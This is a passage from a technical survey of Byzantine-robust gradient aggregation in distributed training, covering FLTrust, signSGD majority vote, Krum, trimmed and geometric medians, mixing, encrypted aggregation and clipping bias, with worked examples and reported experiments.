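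In the five-worker example with g₀ = (1, 0), the honest gradients receive weights close to 1, and (−100, 0) and (−1, 0) receive weight 0. The first coordinate of the result is 0.99, compared with 0.59 for equal weights.

The weights prevent the combined update from ever opposing the server's own, even if every worker is Byzantine, because the component of g along g₀ is ‖g₀‖ · Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ, which is positive whenever any worker has a positive weight. Attackers can still push the update sideways. If half the workers are Byzantine and all honest updates point exactly along g₀, the attackers can shift the result sideways by at most 0.30 times the length of g₀. They do this by sending vectors at about 52° to g₀, since a wider angle reduces their weight too much. With equal weights, the same attackers could cancel the update completely.

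Experiments on six datasets support the method. On one version of MNIST, FLTrust kept the test error at 4% under every attack that Cao and colleagues tried, while an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 10% to 90%. They also designed an attack on FLTrust in which the attackers know g₀ and every honest update, and search for the directions that move the combined update furthest from what it would be without an attack. Even with 60% of workers colluding, the error on MNIST remained 4%, the same as plain averaging without attackers. The search optimises each round separately, so the experiment does not test attackers who plan several rounds ahead.

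Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works as long as the root dataset does not differ too much from the workers' data. Their theorem allows any number of Byzantine workers, but assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution and that the loss is strongly convex. Its bound leaves an error that grows with √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of model parameters and |D₀| the number of root examples. For 100,000 parameters and 100 examples, this factor is about 32, so the theorem guarantees little for a neural network. The error also does not shrink as the workers gather more data, even though they are included for their data.

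The combined update is never longer than g₀, which becomes very short when the model fits the root examples almost perfectly. Training then nearly stops, even if the workers' data could still improve the model.

### Open training of language models

Normalisation is now also used in language-model training runs that anyone can join over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters in such a run. A system called Gauntlet scored each worker's contributions by value and paid the worker accordingly in cryptocurrency.

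In each round, Gauntlet combines updates from the 15 workers with the highest scores. It divides each compressed update by its length before averaging, then uses only the sign of each coordinate of the average. The sign step limits the size of the final update, but without normalisation a single very long vector could still determine most of the signs. Lidin and colleagues argue that normalising loses little because all workers train on data from the same distribution, so honest updates should already have similar lengths.

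By the mean-cosine condition, one Byzantine worker among the 15 cannot reverse the average if ρ is above 1/14, and two cannot if ρ is above 2/13. Each worker was expected to process about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per round, and such large batches help keep ρ high. The condition applies to the average before the sign step, and that step can distort the average's direction further.

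Gauntlet also filters workers by measured loss. A validator, a computer that checks contributions, applies one worker's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a random sample of data. It tests five workers per round and keeps a running ranking. The validator takes the sign of each coordinate in this test too, so multiplying an update by 1,000 does not change its score. Lidin and colleagues say that badly scaled updates will often score poorly, but protection against a pure scaling attack has to come from normalisation.

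Equal lengths give every registered worker the same influence, so someone who registers ten times could gain ten times the influence. Gauntlet counters this by assigning each worker its own data and checking that the worker's update lowers the loss more on that data than on other data. Someone who submits the same update under several names should fail this check. Payments also rise with the square of the difference between a worker's score and the lowest score, which makes running one strong worker more profitable than running several weak ones.

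*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet again to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This time there was no sign step, so the length of the average mattered. Each worker took 30 local steps per round, and the system scaled the resulting updates "relative to their *median* norm". Using the median keeps the combined update at a realistic length and lets it shrink as honest updates shrink. It is unclear from the wording whether short updates are lengthened to the median. If they are not, the method clips updates at the median length rather than normalising them.

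The finished model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored higher than Meta's model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). These scores show that open training can work at this scale, but they are little evidence of what normalisation contributed, because loss-based selection was also protecting the model. For the 1.2-billion-parameter run, Lidin and colleagues write that normalisation "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" and did not affect convergence in simulations with only honest workers, but they give no figures for either claim.

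*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The system splits the model into seven consecutive parts and gives each worker one of them. Workers with the same part take their own optimisation steps and occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters, so they exchange parameters rather than gradients.

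Agora checks each machine's software package before admitting it, to keep out malicious workers. It also monitors every worker's gradients, recording their values before clipping. Clipping inside a worker's own software protects the other workers only while that software runs as intended. An attacker who gets past the check and alters the software can send any parameters, and can control an average of parameters as easily as an average of gradients unless the receiving workers limit what they accept.

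## Sending only the signs

Normalisation fixes the length of each worker's vector. A stricter method fixes the size of every coordinate: each worker sends only a plus or a minus for each model parameter, and the server takes the majority. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, developed this method, signSGD with majority vote, mainly to save communication. The model moves by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · sign(sign(g₁) + … + sign(gₙ))

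where "sign" acts on each coordinate separately. A worker sends and receives one bit per parameter, compared with 32 bits for an ordinary number.

### How taking signs changes the direction

In a model with d parameters, every sign vector has length √d, so an attacker gains nothing by multiplying a gradient by 100. But taking signs also changes the gradient's direction. The gradient (3, 0.1) becomes (1, 1), which is rotated by about 43°, whereas normalising it gives (0.999, 0.033) and keeps its direction.

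The cosine of the angle between a gradient and its sign vector is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries divided by √d times its length, where d is the number of entries. This cosine is always positive, so a small enough step against the signs of the exact gradient lowers the loss. If the entries are spread like draws from a normal distribution, the angle is about 37°. If one entry out of a million dominates, the sign vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

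Bernstein and colleagues explain that sending only the signs helps when the gradient is spread over many coordinates and a few are extremely noisy, because those few then can't dominate the step. If only a few coordinates have a large gradient, all the others still move just as far, which does harm where the loss curves steeply. They found that signSGD converged about as fast as ordinary training on deep networks.

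In the five-worker example, all four honest gradients have a positive first coordinate, so the majority vote there is positive whatever the Byzantine worker sends. The honest second coordinates are 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, so their signs tie and the Byzantine worker decides the vote. It can make the result (1, 1) or (1, −1), each 45° away from the honest average of (1.0, 0). In general, f Byzantine workers can reverse a coordinate's sign only where the honest majority leads by fewer than f votes, but when they do, the update takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction along that coordinate.

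### The 2018 guarantee

*signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proved that the vote can withstand any fraction of adversarial workers below one half. Their adversary is weaker than a Byzantine worker. It computes a gradient estimate as an honest worker would, then multiplies each coordinate by a number it chose before seeing the estimate. It can therefore rescale or reverse its gradient, or randomise the signs, but it cannot react to what others send. Bernstein and colleagues offer this as a model of network faults.

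The theorem assumes that the loss has a lower limit and bounded curvature. Every worker estimates the same gradient, so their data must be similar. The noise in each coordinate has a bounded variance and a symmetric distribution with a single peak. If training runs for T rounds and each worker uses T examples per round, then

(1/T) · Σ E‖∇L(θₜ)‖₁ ≤ (2/√T) · ( s/((1 − 2f/n)·√n) + A )

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, s is the sum, over all coordinates, of the bounds on the noise's standard deviation, and A depends on the starting loss and the curvature. The adversaries enlarge only the noise term, by a factor of 1.67 if they make up 20% of workers and 5 if they make up 40%. The batch size requirement is demanding, since a run of 10,000 rounds needs 10,000 examples per worker in every round.

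Symmetric noise matters because, without it, the sign of a noisy number can be wrong more often than right. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient coordinate that equals 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its average is 4.1, but its sign is negative nine times out of ten. With symmetric, single-peaked noise, the sign an honest worker sends is right at least half the time, however small the gradient. The noise Bernstein and colleagues measured for three parameters of a CIFAR-10 model came close to this shape.

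They also trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with seven workers. It still learned when three of the workers reversed their signs, and lowering the learning rate removed the slight instability this caused. With 7 to 15 honest workers, voting cut training time by about 25% compared with ordinary averaging, but accuracy was slightly lower.

### Attackers who know the true gradient

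A worker that reverses its own noisy gradient sometimes sends the right sign by mistake. An attacker who knows the true gradient can send the wrong sign every time. Let p be the probability that an honest worker has the right sign in a given coordinate. If right signs count as +1 and wrong ones as −1, honest votes average 2p − 1 and the attackers' votes are all −1. The calculation is then the same as for normalised gradients, with 2p − 1 in place of the mean cosine ρ, so the right sign wins on average only if

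f/n < 1 − 1/(2p)

The limit is about 0.17 for p = 0.6 and 0.44 for p = 0.9, and it reaches one half only when honest workers are always right.

Larger batches help here too. If the noise is Gaussian, the true gradient in that coordinate is about 0.25 times the noise's standard deviation when p = 0.6 and 1.28 times when p = 0.9, so raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 takes a batch about 26 times as large. As with normalisation, the protection weakens as the gradient shrinks, because p falls back towards one half.

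Akoun and Meyer (2022), in *signSGD: Fault-Tolerance to Blind and Byzantine Adversaries*, proved convergence under this condition for attackers who see every gradient and collude. They say they do not need symmetric noise, but the lemma behind their convergence rate halves Chebyshev's bound on large errors, a step that is not generally valid for asymmetric noise. For example, a coordinate that equals −0.01 with probability one third and 1.5 otherwise has the wrong sign a third of the time, but the lemma's upper bound is about a quarter. The condition on f/n does not depend on this lemma.

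Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025) reach the same limit in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*. They also formally define an all-knowing attacker and argue that sending the opposite of every true sign does the most damage. Their argument applies to one round at a time, but the bound covers other strategies too, because f attackers can never cast more than f wrong votes in a coordinate.

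Their analysis also shows how fast convergence slows near the limit. The attack multiplies the noise term in the 2018 bound by

√(1 − f/n) · (p − ½) / ((1 − f/n)·p − ½)

For p = 0.9 and 40% attackers, this is 7.7, compared with 5 for the weaker adversary. The printed bound has an extra factor of ¼, which the paper's lemma does not support.

Mengoli and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 27 workers. With batches of 64, training failed when attackers made up more than 33% of the workers. With batches of 512, it succeeded even with 48% attackers. The condition would require p above 0.96 at 48%, but these attackers were weaker than the theorem's because they estimated the true gradient from their own batches, so some of the signs they sent were right. The researchers ran each setting only once.

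### When honest workers disagree

All these guarantees assume that honest workers estimate the same gradient. Suppose three honest workers have different data, and their gradients in some coordinate are +1, +1 and −5. The average is −1, but the majority vote is positive, so the model moves the wrong way even without an attacker. Larger batches cannot correct this, because each worker's sign is already correct, but the signs omit that the third worker's gradient is five times as large as the others.

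*Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains the failure by showing that, for an odd number of workers, the vote equals the sign of the coordinate-wise median gradient. The method therefore drives the median gradient to zero instead of the average. In the paper's example, three workers share a single parameter, and each worker's loss is half the squared distance from the parameter to its target of 1, 2 or 10. The average loss is lowest at 4.33, but voting moves the parameter to about 2 and keeps it there.

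### Adding noise before taking signs

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues have each worker add random noise to its gradient before taking signs. A large gradient then keeps its sign more often than a small one, so the proportion of plus votes carries information about size.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, build the randomness into the sign itself. A worker whose gradient is g in some coordinate sends plus with probability

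(b + g)/(2b)

and minus otherwise, where b is at least as large as the largest honest gradient. With b = 5, the workers at +1 send plus with probability 0.6 and the worker at −5 always sends minus. The vote is now plus only if both of the first two send plus, which happens 36% of the time. It is right in the other 64%, whereas without the randomness it was always wrong.

*Revisiting Distributed Sign-Based Variance Reduction* (Jiang, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that a majority vote can be biased even when each worker's random sign is right on average. If three workers' signs average u, u and −2u, the true gradient is zero but the expected vote is u³, so the model drifts away from the best point. More randomness makes u smaller and shrinks the bias much faster than the signal, so the randomness must grow for the error to vanish.

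In Chen and colleagues' theorem, the noise is proportional to (Td)^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds and d is the number of parameters. For 10,000 rounds and a million parameters, this factor is about 316. Their bound on the squared gradient is of order d^(3/4)/T^(1/4), compared with √d/√T for ordinary training, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four times as many.

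Much less noise can be enough in practice. Chen and colleagues split MNIST among ten workers so that each had only one or two digits. Accuracy was very poor with plain signs and improved with moderate noise. Small batches also helped, because they make gradients noisy. When workers have similar data, the advice is instead to use larger batches, which make the vote more reliable.

Noise also makes the vote easier to attack. Chen and colleagues suspected this, and Jin and colleagues calculated how much protection remains. The honest votes now add up to an average of only Σg/b, where the sum runs over the honest gradients in that coordinate, and each attacker can subtract one vote. The number of attackers therefore has to stay below

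|Σg| / b

In the example with +1, +1 and −5, the bound is 3/5, so the vote cannot tolerate one attacker. If all honest gradients are equal and b equals their magnitude, the bound is the number of honest workers. A single honest worker with an unusually large gradient requires a larger b, which weakens the protection. The bound also approaches zero as the average gradient approaches zero.

Jin and colleagues tested both kinds of sign on MNIST with 31 honest workers, each holding images of two or four digits. The attackers reversed the signs of the true gradient.

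| Digits per worker | Kind of sign | No attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Plain | 70.0% | 47.4% |
| Two | Random | 92.3% | 84.5% |
| Four | Plain | 90.5% | 81.5% |
| Four | Random | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Random signs did better in every case, even under attack, because plain signs lost so much accuracy from heterogeneity alone. But the experiment set b to the largest honest gradient in each coordinate, which nobody would know in practice. With a fixed b, accuracy under attack fell much faster when b was large.

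Jin and colleagues also let the server give more weight to workers that had agreed with earlier votes. On CIFAR-10, five attackers made training diverge without this weighting, and adding it restored nearly all the accuracy. The weighting could penalise honest workers with rare data, since they often disagree with the majority.

### Taking signs before or after combining

Some methods combine the workers' vectors first and then take the sign of the result. This avoids the failure with +1, +1 and −5, because the average, −1, is negative. But, like normalising after averaging, it does not limit one worker's influence. In the five-worker example, the single vector (−100, 0) makes the sign of the first coordinate negative. Taking the sign of each worker's vector before adding them gives a vote of four to one for plus.

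Jiang and colleagues take the sign after combining the workers' updates. Workers send compressed changes in their gradients, and the server adds these to a running estimate of the average gradient and uses the sign of that estimate. This removes the bias that voting has when workers' data differ, but their analysis assumes honest workers. A Byzantine worker could choose every sign by adding a huge vector to the estimate. *Distributed Sign Momentum with Local Steps for Training Transformers* (2024) also applies a sign step to combined updates, which the workers exchange at full precision. Gauntlet also takes the sign after averaging.

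In the language-model experiments in *SignMuon* (2026), each of eight workers sends the signs of its own proposed step, and all of them apply the majority sign for each parameter, with ties counting as plus. *GeoMesh* (2026) also votes on the signs of updates, but it sets the size of the step for each block of parameters by combining a magnitude from each worker. This restores some of the information that signs discard, but it could also make the scaling attack possible again. If the workers average these magnitudes, one of them can report an enormous number and make the whole step too long, even though it has only one vote on the direction.

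## Rejecting outliers and keeping the rest at full length

Outlier rejection requires the server to choose which vectors to remove, whereas clipping, normalisation and signs keep every worker's vector in the result. The server can drop the f longest vectors, but in the five-worker example this removed an honest gradient when the Byzantine worker sent (−1, 0). It can instead judge each vector by its distance from the others. The honest gradients in the example are at most 0.45 apart, while (−1, 0) is at least 1.80 from each of them, so it stands out even though its length is ordinary.

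### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues built Krum on these distances. The server gives each vector xᵢ the score

Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 vectors closest to xᵢ, and outputs the vector with the lowest score. Byzantine workers can lower their scores by sending identical vectors. But Krum requires at least 2f + 3 workers, so at least two of the neighbours in a Byzantine vector's score are honest. The vector can win only if it lies close to some honest ones.

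The server has to compute the distance between every pair of vectors. With n workers and a model of d parameters, the amount of computation grows with dn², so doubling the number of workers quadruples it.

Krum returns a single worker's gradient, with all of its noise. Multi-Krum reduces the noise by averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores. In the five-worker example with m = 4, it keeps the four honest gradients and returns their average, (1.0, 0), whether the Byzantine worker sends (−100, 0) or (−1, 0). Clipping reached at most 0.6 in the first coordinate. When rejection removes exactly the Byzantine vectors, the Byzantine workers have no influence, and the accepted gradients keep their length, so the model moves as far as it would without an attack.

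### Trimmed mean and median

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean rejects single numbers instead of whole vectors. In each coordinate, the server sorts the n values, drops the f smallest and the f largest, and averages the rest:

(s(f + 1) + s(f + 2) + … + s(n − f)) / (n − 2f)

where s(k) is the k-th smallest value. Every remaining value lies between the smallest and the largest honest value, because f Byzantine workers cannot fill the first f + 1 places at either end. The coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle value, or the average of the middle two if n is even.

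The first coordinates in the example are −1, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The trimmed mean drops −1 and 1.2 and returns 0.93, while the median returns 1.0. In the second coordinate, the trimmed mean drops 0.2 and −0.2, which come from two other honest workers. It always discards at least f honest values per coordinate, even when it removes every Byzantine value.

### The geometric median rejects nothing

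The geometric median is the point v that minimises the sum of distances Σ‖xᵢ − v‖. A very distant vector barely moves it, so it resembles a rejection rule. But if v is not itself one of the inputs, the derivative of the sum must be zero there, which means

Σ (xᵢ − v)/‖xᵢ − v‖ = 0

Each term is a vector of length 1 that points from v to one of the inputs, so every worker has the same pull on v, however far away its input is. The geometric median is therefore normalisation around a centre that moves until these unit vectors cancel.

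When all n − f honest workers send the same vector x, the normalised average generally differs from x. The moving centre fixes this. At x, the f Byzantine workers pull with a total force of at most f, and moving the centre away would take a force of more than n − f, so the geometric median is exactly x as long as f is below n/2.

In the five-worker example, the honest unit vectors alone would cancel at a first coordinate of 1.0, and either Byzantine vector pulls it down to about 0.90. Servers usually find the point by repeatedly averaging the vectors with weights 1/‖xᵢ − v‖. The vector (−100, 0) gets only 0.05% of the total weight, but its distance makes its pull as strong as any other vector's.

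Allouah and colleagues' *Fixing by Mixing* lists how much computation these rules need and how robust they are. The values of κ below follow from its formulas, which omit numerical constants.

| Rule | Computing cost grows with | κ for n = 17, f = 1 | First coordinate in the five-worker example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | dn² | 1.07 | 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 (tied scores) |
| Trimmed mean | dn log n | 0.07 | 0.93 |
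| Median | dn | 1.14 | 1.0 |
| Geometric median, to accuracy ε | dn + d/ε² | 1.14 | 0.90 |

The smallest possible κ here is f/(n − 2f), or 0.067. The trimmed mean comes close to this value, but the other three rules have a much larger κ.

### Honest gradients far from the middle

An example from Karimireddy and colleagues shows that loose bounds alone don't explain the high values for Krum and the two medians. An odd number of workers, all honest, each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, and with 1,001 workers the plain average is typically within about 0.03 of it. Krum and both medians return +1 or −1 however many workers there are. Their squared error is about as large as the spread, so κ cannot fall below 1 even if f/n is tiny. The trimmed mean stays close to 0, because dropping 100 values from each end leaves a nearly even mix of +1 and −1.

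A single skewed cluster of values can also cause errors. Karimireddy and colleagues use the probability density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. Adding workers only brings the median of their values closer to 1.26, so a step based on it remains 16% too short. Averaging the values after trimming a tenth from each end gives about 1.34, which is closer to the mean but still too low.

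Such distributions arise when some kinds of data are rare. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Gradients from the same class are much closer together than gradients from different classes, and in any round most workers drew an image from the two most common classes. Krum, the median and the geometric median therefore chose gradients from those classes. The model learnt only those two of the ten classes, although every worker was honest and drew from the same data.

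Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the three rules can fail in this way for any number of workers, even on simple convex problems that ordinary training solves. They advise caution with small batches, which can produce separate clusters of gradients, and with imbalanced data or language tasks, where a few gradients are very large. For standard image recognition with large batches, the noise is nearly Gaussian and the rules may work well enough. The problem is worse when workers hold different data. Li and colleagues found that some robust rules then failed even without Byzantine workers.

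### Perturbations inside the honest spread

Rejection also fails when the Byzantine vectors are not outliers. In "A Little Is Enough", each Byzantine worker sends the honest average shifted by z standard deviations in every coordinate. Suppose five of 25 workers do this with z = 0.5, and the honest coordinates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

Two honest vectors both contain noise, so the squared distance between them is about 2dσ². A Byzantine vector contains only the shift, so its squared distance from an honest one is about 1.25dσ², and the five Byzantine vectors are identical. They are therefore closer to the other vectors than the honest ones are, and Krum selects one of them. The trimmed mean drops five honest values from each end of every coordinate and keeps all five Byzantine values, which make up a third of the remaining 15.

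For a model with many parameters, the expected shifts are as follows.

| Rule | Shift in each coordinate |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.10σ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.17σ |
| Geometric median | 0.26σ |
| Median | 0.32σ |
| Krum | 0.50σ |

All four robust rules do worse than the plain average. The geometric median does worse because the five Byzantine unit vectors point the same way, while the honest ones point mostly in unrelated directions and do little to offset them. A stricter test would not help, since it would remove honest vectors first. Worker momentum helps because it reduces σ and every shift with it.

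### Averaging neighbours or random groups first

The server can also reduce the spread among the honest vectors. In nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, the server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including the vector itself. It then applies a robust rule to the n averages.

In an example with 17 workers and f = 1, nine workers send +1 and eight send −1. Each worker that sent +1 averages all nine +1s with seven of the −1s and gets 0.125. Each worker that sent −1 averages all eight −1s with eight of the +1s and gets 0. The median of these averages is 0.125, which is closer to the true average of 0.059 than the median without mixing, which is 1.

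Mixing also limits the damage from small perturbations but does not exclude them. In the example with 25 workers, every group of 20 nearest neighbours contains all five Byzantine vectors. Each average shifts by about 0.125σ, so any rule applied after mixing does nearly as well as the plain average.

If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

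For the median or the geometric median, κ is (1 + f/(n − 2f))², up to constant factors. Allouah and colleagues use this value in their 2024 paper on clipping, which applies ARC before such rules. With n = 17 and f = 1, it is about 1.14, while the smallest possible κ is about 0.07. The omitted constants may make the true guarantee weaker still.

This hardly improves on the 1.14 for either median alone. The bound becomes useful when Byzantine workers are rarer. With one in 100, it falls to 0.16, while the median's own coefficient stays above 1. It does not help when they are common, as with four in 17, where it is 7.6, compared with 2.1 for the median without mixing.

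Mixing helped much more in experiments than this suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very heterogeneous data. They also tested bucketing, an earlier method in which the server divides the workers into random groups and passes each group's average to the rule. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks, using the highest accuracy reached during each run. Training without attackers reached 98.0%.

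| Robust rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave every rule its best result by this measure, but not under every attack. Under "A Little Is Enough", the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. Bucketing made the geometric median's worst case worse. One Byzantine worker can spoil its whole group, so the number of groups must exceed 2f, which keeps groups small and limits averaging when f is large. Random grouping reduces the spread among honest gradients only on average, so an unlucky division can leave the rule vulnerable.

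In *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering*, Yi, You and colleagues use the same neighbour groups to reject whole vectors. For each vector, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f nearest neighbours. It averages the group with the smallest total and discards the other f vectors. Finding the tightest group around any possible centre is NP-hard. Trying only the received vectors as centres takes time that grows with dn² and finds a group whose total is at most twice the minimum. The rule's coefficient is at most 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², or 0.43 for n = 17 and f = 1.

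Yi and colleagues also argue that the server cannot use distances alone to decide which vectors to keep. They describe two opposing attacks, "sneak" and "siege", that the server cannot tell apart, and no single rule is guaranteed to beat the plain average under both. Their server therefore prepares two candidate models, each using a filter against one of the attacks, and the workers choose between them by measuring the loss on fresh samples of their own data.

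### Which hospitals lose influence

Most of these tests divide a standard dataset artificially among ten or more workers. Groups of hospitals that train a model together are often much smaller, and their data differ naturally. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tests eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, keeping the real divisions between institutions. The tasks are predicting heart disease with data from four hospitals, predicting breast cancer survival with data from six regions, and classifying skin lesions with data from six centres. Each institution took a turn as the attacker. The study comprises 54,214 training runs, mostly with 20 random seeds per setting.

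Krum needs five workers to tolerate one attacker, so the four hospitals cannot use it. The trimmed mean keeps only the middle two of their four values in each coordinate, which makes it identical to the median.

Malkani first measured each institution's influence when nobody attacked but the server still guarded against one attacker. In the table, 1 means an equal share of influence, and the percentages are shares of the training data.

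| Dataset | Least influence under the median | Least influence under the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Switzerland (6%): 0.49 | Switzerland (6%): 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | South (18%): 0.64 | West (19%): 0.40 |
| Skin lesions | Centre 0 (53%): 0.48 | Centre 0 (53%): 0.43 |

The institutions that lost influence were generally those whose updates lay furthest from the rest. In the heart data this was the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, but in the skin data it was the centre with over half the images.

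The effect on accuracy varied. On the skin data, the median reduced balanced accuracy from the plain average's 49.6% to 44.3% by discounting centre 0, but the geometric median raised accuracy on the smallest centre's images from 76.6% to 91.3%. On the heart data, the median slightly improved both overall accuracy and the lowest accuracy at any hospital. Krum did badly with six workers. On the breast cancer data, it chose the update from Canada, which had only 40 training patients, 4.4 times as often as if it had chosen all workers equally, and the model's score for ranking patients by risk fell from 82.0 to 69.0. Centred clipping stayed within 0.2 points of the plain average on both six-worker datasets.

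Weighting updates by the amount of data restores influence to large institutions, but can give one of them complete control. Centre 0 holds more than half the total weight, so the weighted median is just centre 0's update. Accuracy on centre 1's images was 74.3% with a weighted average but 43.1% with the weighted median, and the five smaller centres gained almost nothing from taking part. Overall accuracy dropped to about 12% under most attacks by centre 0. Malkani recommends ignoring the weights when deciding which values to reject, then applying them to the values that remain.

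When a large hospital attacks, training also loses its honest data. To separate the two effects, Malkani repeated the runs without the attacking hospital, while the others processed the same batches. When centre 0 attacked, the median lost 7.5 points because of the missing data and only 3.8 because of the attack. The plain average lost 10.6 and 8.5 points respectively. On the heart data, an attack by Cleveland, the largest hospital, did almost no damage to the median, but the median lost 19.1 points because Cleveland's data were missing. Averaged over all attackers on the heart data, the median reached 64.4% and the plain average 64.3%, so robustness brought no practical benefit.

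A version of the "A Little Is Enough" attack with z = 1 harmed robust rules more than it harmed the plain average, as in the calculation with 25 workers. In the heart data, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median, but only 0.3 under the plain average.

All the models in the study were linear. The breast cancer test data included only 32 deaths, so those regional results are uncertain. The heart data came from only four hospitals, so they are weak evidence for a link between distance and influence.

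### Comparing updates that the server cannot read

Krum, mixing and the trimmed mean all compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, use several servers and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Decryption needs the cooperation of every server, so one honest server can block it. For Krum, a round works as follows:

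1. The servers jointly create a secret random number r and publish it in encrypted form.
2. Each worker splits its update into one part per server, multiplies each part by the encrypted r and sends the results to the servers.
3. For each pair of workers, the servers subtract and square the encrypted values, coordinate by coordinate.
4. The servers jointly decrypt the results, which have the form r²(uᵢ − uⱼ)², where uᵢ and uⱼ are entries of the two updates.
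5. They add these up and choose the update with the lowest Krum score. The factor r² is the same everywhere, so it does not affect the choice.

For the trimmed mean, the servers decrypt r(uᵢ − uⱼ) instead. Its sign shows which entry is larger, so they can sort the encrypted entries. A sorting scheme with on the order of n log² n comparisons avoids comparing every pair.

Workers also publish a commitment to each entry, which the servers use to check one another's calculations. If a check fails, an honest server stops the round. The commitment to an entry u is gᵘ, where g is public, so anyone could compute gᵘ for every plausible rounded value of u and look for a match. RoFL's commitments prevent this by including a secret random mask. Multiplying every difference by the same factor r also leaves the ratios between them visible. Kasyap and colleagues add a random number to each result so that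 a worker and a server cannot work out r together, but the number must be small enough to preserve the order.

Comparing encrypted updates requires a lot of communication. The table gives the amount for a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers.

| Workers | Length limit | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 GB | 0.06 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 50 | 0.005 GB | 0.82 GB | 3.2 GB |
| 100 | 0.005 GB | 2.3 GB | 13.0 GB |
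| 200 | 0.005 GB | 5.9 GB | 26.2 GB |

With 100 workers, Krum needs about 2,600 times as much communication as a length limit. The figure for 200 workers is only twice as large, which may be too low because there are four times as many pairs of workers. The servers do most of the computation. Each worker needs about 0.18 seconds, but with 100 workers, the servers took over 100 seconds for Krum and 161 seconds for the encrypted part of the trimmed mean.

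Kasyap and colleagues report that PRoVEFL is up to 100 times faster than Prio and ten times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that also divide trust among servers. They measured both speed-ups with a limit on the largest entry of an update, which does not require comparing workers.

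## What shortened gradients cost in bias and speed

A server cannot detect when an attack is under way, so it has to guard against attacks in every round. If every worker is honest, shortening their gradients can only distort or delay training. The average of the shortened gradients may differ from the true average gradient. This gap is called clipping bias, and it causes training to settle on the wrong model.

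### Ten honest workers

Suppose ten honest workers train a model with a single parameter θ. Each worker's loss is half the squared distance from θ to its own target, so its gradient is θ minus the target. Nine workers have a target of 0, and the tenth has a target of 10.

Plain averaging ends at θ = 1, where the average loss is lowest. At that point, nine gradients equal +1 and the tenth equals −9, so they cancel.

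Clipping at C = 2 shortens the tenth gradient to −2. The gradients now sum to zero where 9θ = 2, so training ends at θ = 2/9. Normalisation gives all ten gradients length 1. For any θ between 0 and 10, nine gradients are then +1 and one is −1, so each step lowers θ, and training ends at θ = 0 if the steps are small.

| What the server does | Final θ | Loss of each of the nine | Loss of the tenth | Average loss |
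|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 1 | 0.50 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| Clips at C = 2, then averages | 0.22 | 0.02 | 47.8 | 4.8 |
| Normalises, then averages | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 5.0 |

For any C up to 9, training with clipped gradients converges to C/9, which is Huber's estimate for the ten targets. Clipping leaves the solution unchanged only if C is at least 9, the length of the longest honest gradient at that solution.

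Setting the limit from the received gradients does not help in this case. With ten workers and f = 1, ARC shortens the longest gradient to the length of the second longest. When θ is between 0 and 5, the tenth gradient becomes −θ and cancels one of the other nine. If the server then averages the gradients, the model still moves to 0.

The tenth worker could be a hospital with unusual patients. Clipping raises its loss by 7.3 and lowers each other worker's loss by less than 0.5. If its target were 1,000 instead of 10, plain averaging would end at 100, but clipping would still end at 2/9. This insensitivity protects the model from a Byzantine worker, but the server cannot have that protection without also limiting honest workers with rare data. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which underrepresented classes had longer gradients,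 so clipping probably affects those classes most.

### Clipping the average or each gradient

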